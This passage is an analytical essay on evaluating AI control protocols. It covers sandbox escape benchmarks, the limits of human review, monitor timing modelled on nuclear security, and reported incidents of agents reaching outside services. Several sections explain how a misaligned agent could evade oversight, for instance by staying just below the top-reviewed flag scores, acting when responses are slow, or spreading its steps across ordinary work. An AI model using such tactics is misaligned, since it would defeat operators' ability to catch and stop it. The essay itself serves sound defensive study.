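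These safety scores don't carry over to an agent that works against its operators. They measure attacks in which an outsider's text has to redirect a model that would otherwise do what its user asked, and such an attack fails whenever the model ignores the text or follows it incompetently. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, perhaps because they couldn't carry out the attacker's goal. An uncooperative agent doesn't need to be redirected, is already familiar with its task and tools, and can choose when to act. A detector that searches incoming text for planted instructions would find none, and a filter that lets the model pick its own tools depends on the model's honesty.

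Even if a trustworthy program picked the tools instead, the filter's 7.5% would be too optimistic. The tools sufficed for the attack in 17% of cases, so in more than half of those, something other than the filter, such as the model ignoring the text, must have stopped it. An agent that wanted the attack to succeed would have no reason to ignore the text.

*Bounded Agents* comes closer to a control evaluation. It uses AgentDojo's tasks but inserts the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the model, so the result no longer depends on whether the model follows the injected instructions. It tests 609 pairs of tasks and attacks this way and measures usefulness on 949 pairs. Even without a defence, some of the inserted calls did no harm because the agent hadn't yet collected the data they needed. A red team that planned its attempts would have had the agent collect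 the data first. The method therefore tests whether a limit blocks a given action, but testers still need a red team to find out what an agent could do with the actions the limit allows.

AgentDojo may also overstate how useful an agent remains under strict limits, since a defence can disregard most outside instructions there without losing many tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) places an automated guard in front of the agent's tools and scores it on AgentDojo for both attack success and completed tasks. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in areas such as shopping and software development and includes some helpful third-party instructions. A guard that blocks everything from third parties would make the agent fail AgentDyn tasks that it should have completed. The drop in ordinary tasks completed under a limit transfers to control evaluations better than any other figure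 from these benchmarks, because it doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

### Simulated and real sandboxes

AgentDojo simulates mailboxes and bank accounts, and its agents can act only through 74 tools. If the testers remove a tool, the agents have no way to use it. Similarly, in a control evaluation with a simulated network, "no internet" means that the program returns an error when an agent tries to connect. Such tests can estimate how much a limit helps if it holds. They cannot show whether it would hold in practice, because that depends on the isolation software, the network rules and the people who set them up, none of which are part of the simulation.

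Real sandboxes also have deliberate openings. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI's training environment isn't fully separated from outside networks, because staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments. A simulation that leaves out those connections tests a tighter sandbox than the one OpenAI uses.

A security assessment has to test the barrier itself. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) does this for containers, a common and fairly light form of isolation. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 18 tasks, each with a known type of weakness built in. They placed every container inside a virtual machine so that a model that escaped would still be enclosed. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded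 in 49% of its runs overall. It and GPT-5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model in the original group succeeded at the two hardest. Success rose steadily as the models got more computing, and many runs cost only about a dollar.

These percentages are not the chance that a company's sandbox will fail, because the researchers put the weaknesses there. That chance has two factors:

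chance of failure = chance that a usable flaw exists × chance that the agent finds and exploits it

The benchmark helps estimate how often an agent would exploit a flaw, but only for known types of weakness and with nobody monitoring. Only an examination of the company's own setup can help estimate how likely it is to contain such a flaw. If, to use invented figures, 10% of setups like the company's contain one and the agent would exploit it half the time, the barrier fails 5% of the time.

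The internet-access example can include that figure. If 5% of successful attempts under the no-internet limit actually have full access, the average loss from a successful attempt rises from 1 to 1.45 and the expected loss per attempt rises from 0.20 to 0.29, still well below the approved list's 0.60. Even if the approved list never failed, the share would have to reach 22% for the two limits to have the same expected loss. In this example, a rough assessment of the barrier is enough to show which limit reduces expected loss more.

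An assessment goes out of date quickly, though. Marchand and colleagues had to revise their paper within two months of publishing the benchmark, because a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had saturated it. Building a test environment without gaps is also hard. During development, the researchers found and had to close four unintended ways to complete their tasks. The test environment therefore needs checking too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SandboxEval, a tool that probes a safety-testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

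OpenAI tests its own containment with agents, which found previously unknown flaws while working on isolated copies of its infrastructure with access to code and configuration details. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, so the results apply to the sandbox tested, not to every sandbox the company runs. Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as testing went on. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that few flaws were left or that these agents could not find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find more, and it plans to make such tests part of deciding whether a new training run can go ahead.

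Someone outside the company also needs to check the repairs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

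## How much does human audit catch?

Testers who run control evaluations often assume that an engineer who audits a harmful trajectory will catch the attempt. This lets them score a protocol without hiring anyone to read trajectories. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues relied on this assumption when they introduced control evaluations.

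In practice, review catches an attempt only if the monitor flags it, someone opens the flag, and that person recognises the harm:

share caught = monitor's hit rate × share of harmful flags opened × share recognised

Assuming that reviewers recognise every harmful trajectory they read favours protocols that depend on people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team makes 100 attempts against a protocol of monitoring and review, and an engineer opens 85 of them. Under this assumption, the testers report a safety score of 85%. A sandbox in the same test blocks 75 attempts, so it ranks lower. But if the engineer recognises only 70% of the harmful trajectories she reads, review catches about 60 attempts, fewer than the sandbox blocks. The two protocols tie when she recognises about 88%.

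Testers who assume perfect audits also leave the good work that she wrongly rejects out of the usefulness score.

### How many flags people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what AI companies have disclosed about human review of their own agents. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's disclosures imply that 0.001–0.01% of its internal coding trajectories were escalated. At that rate, a company with a million trajectories a week would escalate between 10 and 100.

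These figures are rough. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from the number of flags and Anthropic's statement that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. That gives 50–100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so the totals may have changed. OpenAI's figure covers only coding and counts escalations, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

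We also can't infer the detection rate from the small share of transcripts that humans review. Nearly all the unread transcripts are presumably harmless, and the 50 that Anthropic's reviewers pick aren't a random sample, because AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. Those 50 could include most of the serious cases or almost none, depending on how well the filter works.

Nobody outside the companies can tell which is true. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in real trajectories and measuring how many the monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after them. Apollo has an interest in saying more testing is needed, but the companies' own statements support the finding. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability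 standards for human reviewers as future work.

The outside assessments at OpenAI may fill part of this gap. According to ITPro, Apollo will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, and METR will assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But records of interventions only cover what people stopped, so they would omit any harmful trajectory that a reviewer read and let through.

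### One million trajectories and 50 reviews

A shortage of reviewers can change which improvement to a protocol helps most, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose a company's agents produce one million trajectories a week, 10 of them harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful trajectories and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff have time to read 50 flagged trajectories a week, which they choose at random. These numbers are invented, though the flag rate is close to Anthropic's.

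Each week, the monitor flags 9 harmful trajectories and about 1,000 harmless ones. Staff read about 5% of the flags, so they see an average of 0.45 harmful trajectories a week, or roughly one every two weeks. The protocol as a whole therefore catches less than 5% of harmful trajectories, even though the monitor flags 90% of them.

The company could raise the monitor's hit rate from 90% to 99%, halve its false alarms, or double the number of reviews. If staff pick flags to review at random, raising the hit rate helps least. It adds 0.9 harmful flags to a pile of 1,009, and staff still read only 5% of the pile. Halving the false alarms nearly halves the pile, so staff read almost twice as large a share of it. Doubling the reviews has about the same effect.

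This order holds only while reviewers are scarce. A company that could read all 1,009 flags would see all 9 harmful cases among them. The better hit rate would raise that to 9.9, while reducing false alarms would save staff time but catch no more cases. At 20 minutes a flag, reading them all takes about 336 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time engineers.

### Reading the most suspicious cases first

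Most monitors can score each trajectory, so staff can review the highest scores first. How much this helps depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless work. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful trajectories follow separate bell curves of the same width, as in the standard model of signal detection theory. A hit rate of 90% with 0.1% false alarms puts the centres of the curves 4.4 standard deviations apart. The 50 highest scores would then include 6.7 of the 10 harmful trajectories, about 15 times as many as 50 flags chosen at random.

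| | Harmful cases read per week, random choice | Harmful cases read per week, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 0.45 | 6.7 |
| Hit rate of 99% | 0.49 | 9.3 |
| Half the false alarms | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| Twice the reviews | 0.89 | 7.4 |

The ranking has reversed. For a monitor to reach a 99% hit rate with the original false alarm rate, its two curves must be 5.4 standard deviations apart. Halving the false alarms at the original hit rate takes a gap of only 4.6, so it is a much smaller improvement. Random review wastes most of the larger improvement because it treats a trajectory that barely passed the threshold the same as the most alarming one of the week. The value of research on monitors therefore depends on how staff choose what to read.

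The estimate of 6.7 harmful cases is optimistic, because real scores may not follow bell curves as far out as the top 50 in a million and a red team would adapt. An agent that knows staff read the top 50 can avoid review by looking less suspicious than the fiftieth case. Random review gives every flag the same chance of being read, so a company could guard against this by reading the top 40 and choosing the other 10 at random. Under the same bell curves, the top 40 would still include 6.5 harmful cases.

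### Rare targets

Reviewers who choose flags at random find less than one harmful case per 100 flags they read. Psychologists have studied how such rarity affects people searching images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* credits the first of these experiments to Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). In that experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

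Other studies have found similar effects, some of them larger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates at work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is unlikely to be the only cause of those misses. Training doesn't remove the effect, which studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, so 1% is not extreme.

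If the 30% miss rate applied to the company with random review, its staff would recognise 0.31 harmful cases a week instead of 0.45. Reading the highest scores first should help here too, because about 13% of the cases they read would be harmful. Halving false alarms would roughly double the frequency of harmful cases from 0.9% to 1.8%. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found, in an experiment with targets of different frequencies, that performance improved in steps as a target became more common. Fewer false alarms might therefore improve the reviewers' judgement as well as save them time.

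It isn't clear how far these results carry over to audits of agents. Looking for a knife in an X-ray image takes seconds and depends mostly on noticing it. An engineer who reads a trajectory for 20 minutes has to work out what the agent was doing and why. In both tasks, though, the reviewer decides when to stop looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used signals that appeared only briefly, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A trajectory also stays in view, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing may move on too soon.

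Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely see a target become quicker to answer that there isn't one. In signal detection terms, their threshold for reporting a target rises, while their ability to tell harmful from harmless stays the same. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention instead. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials.

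Attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved detection was to add short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also raised false alarms, which suggests that it worked more by making people readier to report a target than by making them better at recognising one.

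A control evaluation can easily hide this problem. Red-team attempts take a lot of work to make, so testers have a good reason to show auditors a set in which half the trajectories are harmful. If auditors behave like the people in the 2005 experiment, they will catch 93% of the harmful trajectories in the test but 70% at work. Testers need to mix the attempts with enough harmless trajectories to match the frequency of harmful ones that auditors would see at work.

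### Approval fatigue

After approving a long run of harmless requests, people may start to approve them with little scrutiny, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents make this more likely. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to hand the review to more AI agents. Anthropic has acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Careful reading also delays the agent, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

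In a 2026 trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic, 86% of participants' choices were the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. But Pistillo and colleagues cite this figure without saying how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so we can't tell from it how much the agents influenced them. The figure is also better evidence of deference than of fatigue.

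Even a well-rested reviewer may defer too much to an automated aid. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people who use an imperfect aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This is especially worrying when reviewers read an AI-written summary before the trajectory, because they may stop looking if the summary leaves out the harmful step.

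None of these findings measures how recognition falls as a reviewer reads more flags in a day, and a company needs to know this before it asks the same staff to read faster. Suppose staff read the highest-scoring flags first and recognise 70% of the harmful cases they read. If they halve their time per flag and read 100 a week instead of 50, they see 7.4 harmful cases instead of 6.7. A fall in recognition from 70% to 63% would cancel that gain. If staff chose flags at random, recognition could fall almost to 35% before reading faster meant catching fewer harmful cases.

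### Skill that fades without practice

Reviewers' skill can also decline over months or years because monitors do most of the checking. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at Redwood Research, published a model of this in September 2026. In the model, reviewers work with an automated checker, which in a control evaluation would be the monitor. Their skill fades unless they practise or train, and both cost money.

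The model uses the gap between the two bell curves again, this time for everything the reviewers and the monitor know together. Independent evidence adds up in the square of the gap:

gap² = basic evidence + human skill + monitor

A better monitor reduces how much extra skill adds while the monitor works, so an organisation that minimises its total expected costs pays for less practice. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their monitor, with false alarms fixed at 5%.

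| Monitor | Skill the staff keep | Errors detected with the monitor | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest monitor does best while the monitor is working but worst when it fails. This isn't due to carelessness, because its expected costs, including all the harm from undetected errors, are lower than they would be with a weaker monitor. But a low average gives little protection against an agent that can choose when to act. The organisation misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, but 78.5% at the start of a monitor failure that follows a long period of working normally.

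Fading skill also matters while the monitor works. The monitor has flagged every case the auditor reviews, so a bare flag doesn't help her tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and she has to rely on her own skill. Suppose her skill starts at 5.12, as in the top row, and falls by 10% each period because she gets no useful practice. By the model's formula, she recognises 75% of harmful cases at first, 57% after five periods and 41% after ten. With the same monitor and audit budget, the protocol then catches little more than half of what it caught at the start. A control evaluation that assumed perfect audits would give it the same safety score throughout.

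Retraining takes time to help. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, skill again fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a certain level of skill throughout an interruption must therefore start with 37% more. High detection targets also require more skill. If false alarms stay at 5%, detecting 99% of attempts without the monitor takes 6.3 times the skill that the middle organisation keeps.

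All the model's percentages are simulated, and the result depends on its assumptions. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and a better monitor of that kind could lead an organisation to keep more skill. The model also assumes that evidence from people and monitors is independent, which would be wrong if they shared blind spots.

There is some evidence, mostly from medicine and aviation, that skills fade without practice. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study measured the right outcome, but it was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Auditing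 AI agents is a newer job than medicine or flying, and few people may have much skill to lose yet. Agents are also changing quickly, so even an auditor who stays in practice might fall behind.

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return. They would base the minimum on how much the reviewers need to detect rather than on hours.

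### Planted flaws

A company can test its reviewers by planting flaws in the work they check and counting how many they find. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as code changes that contain a backdoor, across all of an AI company's agent activity and reporting the share that both monitors and human reviewers miss.

American regulators already require tests like this in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

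A control evaluation can use the red team's attempts as planted flaws. Suppose the testers spread 200 of them over several months of the company's traffic, at a million trajectories a week. The monitor flags 180, and staff who read a random 5% of the flags open only 9. This tests the whole protocol fairly, but 9 cases are too few to measure how well reviewers recognize flaws. To measure that, the testers have to put flaws directly into the pile that reviewers will read. They also have to add harmless cases and count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

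Even then, the result probably overstates real detection. People behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Planting also makes harmful cases more common, and in the search experiments people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If 5 of the 50 cases that staff read each week are plants, at least 10% are harmful, compared with less than 1% under ordinary random review. Testers can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, whereas an agent working against its operators can look for others.

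A company could keep planting flaws indefinitely so that reviewers always expect to find something, but the evidence that this works is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Researchers are still testing the idea more than two decades after the first experiments, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as stubborn.

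A catch rate that is probably too high can still be enough to rank review against another safeguard. If reviewers recognise 80% of the planted flaws, they will probably recognise no more than 80% of real ones. In the example with 85 attempts opened, they would then catch at most about 68, so the sandbox that blocks 75 would rank higher.

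## Does the alarm come in time to stop the harm?

An engineer can recognise a harmful trajectory and still be too late to prevent the harm. People who protect nuclear sites from theft and sabotage face the same problem, and they analyse it in terms of detection by sensors, delay by fences and locked doors, and response by guards. A site with excellent sensors is still insecure if an intruder can finish before the guards arrive.

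*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a way to calculate this risk. The method, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, came from Sandia Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, and was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. It calculates the probability of interruption, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the probability that the response force arrives before the adversary completes the task. Sandia also meant the method to guide spending. *PC EASI* describes a version that graphs how sensitive the result is to each input, and site owners could use these graphs to choose their next upgrade.

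In a control evaluation, monitoring corresponds to detection, sandboxing to delay and escalation to response.

### The chance of interruption

A harmful attempt usually takes several steps, and each step that a monitor could notice is a detection point. The calculation runs over all of them:

chance of interruption = sum over detection points of (chance of first detection there × chance that the response takes less time than remains)

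Someone also has to receive the alarm. In *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, the chance of an alarm depends on the chance of detection and the chance that a message reaches the response force. If a monitor detects 90% of attempts but its messages reach the engineer on call 80% of the time, she learns of 72% of the attempts.

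Suppose the billing agent tries to leak the customer records. It finds them, copies them and then uploads them. The monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each step, whether or not it detected the others. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Minutes remaining until the leak is complete | Chance of first detection here |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 60 | 50% |
| Copying | 20 | 25% |
| Upload | 5 | 12.5% |

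The last column halves from row to row because a step can produce the first flag only if the monitor missed the earlier steps. Altogether, the monitor flags 87.5% of attempts. But if the response takes 30 minutes, only a flag at the lookup leaves enough time to stop the attempt, so the chance of interruption is 50%.

The critical detection point is the last step at which more time remains than the response takes. With a 30-minute response, that step is the lookup, and detection any later comes too late. Even a monitor that detected every upload would leave the chance of interruption at 50%.

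The company can make copying the critical detection point in two ways, both of which raise the chance of interruption to 75%. It can cut the response to 10 minutes, or it can add 15 minutes of delay between copying and uploading, perhaps with a tighter sandbox, so that the agent still needs 35 minutes after it copies the records. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes the purpose of delay as increasing the adversary's task time, but where the delay falls also matters. If the company added the 15 minutes between the lookup and the copying, the agent would still need only 20 minutes after copying, and the chance of interruption would stay at 50%.

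A faster response and a longer delay look equally good here only because the agent has one path. A red team would look for others. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is training software that finds the paths with the lowest chance of interruption. Suppose the agent could also leak the records in a single step that takes 20 minutes, and that the monitor detects this step 90% of the time. With a 30-minute response, the chance of interruption on this path is zero, so the agent should take it. The extra delay before uploads isn't on this path, and delay helps only on the paths where the company puts it. A faster response helps on every path. Cutting the response time to 10 minutes raises the chance of interruption to 90% on this path and 75% on the original one.

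The average response time isn't enough for this calculation. If engineers respond in 10 minutes by day and 50 minutes by night, the average is 30 minutes, and attempts spread evenly over day and night have a 62.5% chance of being interrupted on the original path. If an agent waits for night, the chance falls to 50%. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment* criticises EASI for treating the critical detection point as fixed. When the paper's model varied the inputs at random, the critical detection point moved and the estimates spread out. Its sensitivity analysis identified the presence of insiders and the variability of the response force as important factors.

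### Why late flags inflate the safety score

Testers who count every flag as a success would give the protocol in the example a safety score of 87.5%, whatever the response time. They would also misjudge improvements to the monitor. The next table shows the chance of interruption when developers raise detection at one step from 50% to 80%. The last column uses 35 seconds, the limit OpenAI has set for one part of its response.

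| Monitor | 30-minute response | 10-minute response | 35-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Better at the lookup | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Better at copying | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Better at the upload | 50% | 75% | 95% |

A test that counts flags reports the last column in every case, so research on noticing uploads appears as valuable as research on noticing lookups. With a 30-minute response, better detection of lookups is worth 30 points and better detection of uploads is worth nothing.

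This mistake probably favours late detection quite strongly, because harm is easier to detect late. An agent sending customer records to an unknown server is plainly suspicious, while one looking up a table may just be doing its job. Developers who want more flags for a given number of false alarms will tend to get them from the end of the trajectory.

Testers can record when each flag came and when the harm was complete, and count a success only if there was enough time between them to respond. This works with recorded trajectories if the steps have timestamps and the monitor, when deciding whether to flag a step, sees only the trajectory up to that point. Testers also need realistic response times, preferably from drills that include nights and weekends.

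The chance of interruption also depends on how often the monitor checks. With a 10-minute response, the original monitor gives a 75% chance of interruption if it reads each step immediately. If it reads the trajectory only every 30 minutes, the minimum frequency OpenAI plans for its largest training runs, the chance drops to about 58%, because copying leaves enough time to respond only if the next check falls within 10 minutes.

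A flag at the end of a trajectory can still come in time. An agent that hides a flaw in a code change does no harm until the company adopts the change, so a monitor that reads the finished session can catch the flaw in time if the company holds the change until the review is over. This delay often has little downside, but it can't help with actions that take effect at once.

Detection after the harm still has some value, since a company may be able to replace a stolen password before anyone uses it. Sicherhan's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* models the chance of discovering a theft of nuclear material afterwards, through periodic activities such as inventories. Control evaluations could likewise report late detection as a separate figure. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes a case where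 detection took 54 days. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. By then, OpenAI could tell the Australian government about the access but could no longer prevent it.

### Where the comparison with physical security is loose

An agent that has found a flaw in a sandbox may need only seconds to use it again, whereas a burglar needs about as long to break through a second wall of the same kind as the first. Some sandboxes remove a route entirely, so there is no task time to measure. Sandboxes can also help with detection, because a blocked connection is a warning sign. Similarly, a monitor that blocks actions automatically provides both detection and response.

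It's also harder to say when an agent's attempt begins. Someone climbing a fence at night is already an intruder, but an agent has permission to be inside and a legitimate reason to open many of the files. Pistillo and colleagues describe misaligned agents in AI companies as having a privileged "insider" position. Such an agent can spread its preparations over weeks of ordinary work, and perhaps no single step will be suspicious enough to serve as a detection point.

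In physical security, guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. For this reason, Gordon and Wyss (2005) include a separate probability of neutralisation in their assessment of two methods for analysing combined cyber and physical attacks. For an agent, the equivalent is the chance that an order to stop works. If the stop fails one time in ten, the 75% in the example falls to 67.5%.

Agents may also get faster, but the people who respond to them probably won't. If the billing agent worked three times as fast, the times remaining would shrink to 20 minutes, just under 7 minutes and just under 2 minutes. A 30-minute response would always come too late, and a 10-minute response would interrupt 50% of attempts instead of 75%. A new model could therefore reverse a ranking that puts monitoring ahead of response, even if the protections stayed the same.

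### The lags in OpenAI's September 2026 incident

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. Mediafax reports that the monitor flagged this about 15 minutes later and that a human reviewer started work three minutes after the flag. The run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, which makes about 168 minutes in all. (Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts the two and a half hours from the flag, so its total is three minutes shorter.)

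If an agent in the same position had been trying to cause serious harm, the actual lags would have let OpenAI stop the harm only if it took more than 168 minutes. The table shows which other harms OpenAI would have stopped if it had eliminated just one of the lags.

| Lag | Length | Further harms prevented by eliminating it |
|---|---|---|
| From outside access to flag | 15 minutes | Those that take 153–168 minutes |
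| From flag to human review | 3 minutes | Those that take 165–168 minutes |
| From review to stop | 150 minutes | Those that take 18–168 minutes |

Shortening the last lag would clearly have helped most. An instant monitor would have helped only against a narrow range of slow harms. When harm builds up steadily, as when an agent copies records one after another, a minute saved from any lag prevents the same amount of harm, but the last lag had by far the most minutes to save.

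The monitor and the reviewer were both quick by OpenAI's standards. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web. It also allows staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm, but the stop took far longer. According to Forkast, an automatic shutdown should have ended the September run but failed. Better detection could not have made up for that failure.

The monitor didn't do as well in other incidents. OpenAI later found more cases in which agents had reached outside services, and Mediafax reports that the monitor hadn't rated all of them as severely as expected. Some alerts were also misread. The agent hadn't got the information it wanted, so its attempt to reach the outside seemed to have failed, but its requests had gone out. Stopping agents faster wouldn't have helped in cases where nobody saw a reason to stop them. The September lags are therefore a reason to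 work on faster stops for cases where the alert is already enough to make someone act, but they are little guide to how common those cases are.

### A stop within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job has an identifier, which it must include in each request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped it. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

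The design deals with the kind of failure that occurred in September, because it doesn't rely on a job to shut itself down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that research code changes too often and varies too much between teams to hold critical protections. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

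If the reviewer in September had ordered such a stop as soon as she opened the case, the model's output would have ended within 19 minutes of the outside access. The monitor's 15 minutes would then have been about 80% of the total, so faster detection would have been the next improvement to look for. But the 35 seconds are counted from when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time a reviewer needs to decide. After the incident, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening as well as its technology, which suggests that the failed shutdown wasn't the only problem.

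Stopping an agent faster may not help much if the decision to stop it is still slow. Suppose the 30-minute response in the billing example consists of 20 minutes of review and 10 minutes of shutting the agent down. Cutting the shutdown to 35 seconds reduces the total to just over 20 minutes, which is still slightly too long to interrupt an attempt flagged at copying, so the chance of interruption stays at 50%. Also shortening the review by one minute would raise that chance to 75%. Response times vary in practice, so the real change would be more gradual, but the value of a faster shutdown would still depend on the length of the review.

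CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) repeats a question from the technology news site The Register about how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds. It also asks how soon the monitor would raise the alarm, which is probably the more important question, since the September flag took about 25 times as long. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that a stopped job gets no more output from the model but can keep running its own programs. A file transfer already under way might therefore finish. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts stopped good work.

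A company can remove the human decision from the response time by pausing the agent first and reviewing the case afterwards. OpenAI's monitor can send a stop instruction directly to Control Room. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session and then ask the user about it. In the billing example, an automatic pause within 35 seconds raises the chance of interruption to 87.5%, and improving detection of uploads then helps as much as improving detection of lookups.

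The drawback of automatic pauses is that every false alarm stops an agent that was doing good work. In the earlier example of a company with a million trajectories a week, the monitor raised about 1,000 false alarms and staff had time to read only 50 flags. If the company paused every flagged agent until someone had read its trajectory, more than 950 agents would still be paused at the end of the first week. If it released them unread after an hour, the pause would only delay any harmful ones among them. To make automatic pauses work, this company would need more reviewers or a monitor with far fewer false alarms.

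## Do the layers fail together?

A company that runs both a sandbox and a monitor hopes that each will stop the attempts the other misses. Suppose testers evaluate the two separately and find that each misses 10% of harmful attempts. Multiplying these rates to conclude that 1% of attempts get past both is valid only if the two layers' failures are independent.

The 1% estimate is correct only if the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. It should use the monitor's miss rate on attempts that get past the sandbox, but the testers measured its miss rate on all attempts. If attempts that get past the sandbox also tend to be harder for the monitor to catch, more than 1% will succeed. If the two miss exactly the same attempts, 10% will succeed and the second protection adds nothing.

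The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. A developer who multiplies the failure rates can therefore make almost any stack of mediocre protections look extremely safe. Testing won't show whether the layers are independent when the failure rates are this low. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be ultra-reliable.

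### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The technique works best if the programmers make unrelated mistakes, and software engineers have argued for decades about whether they do.

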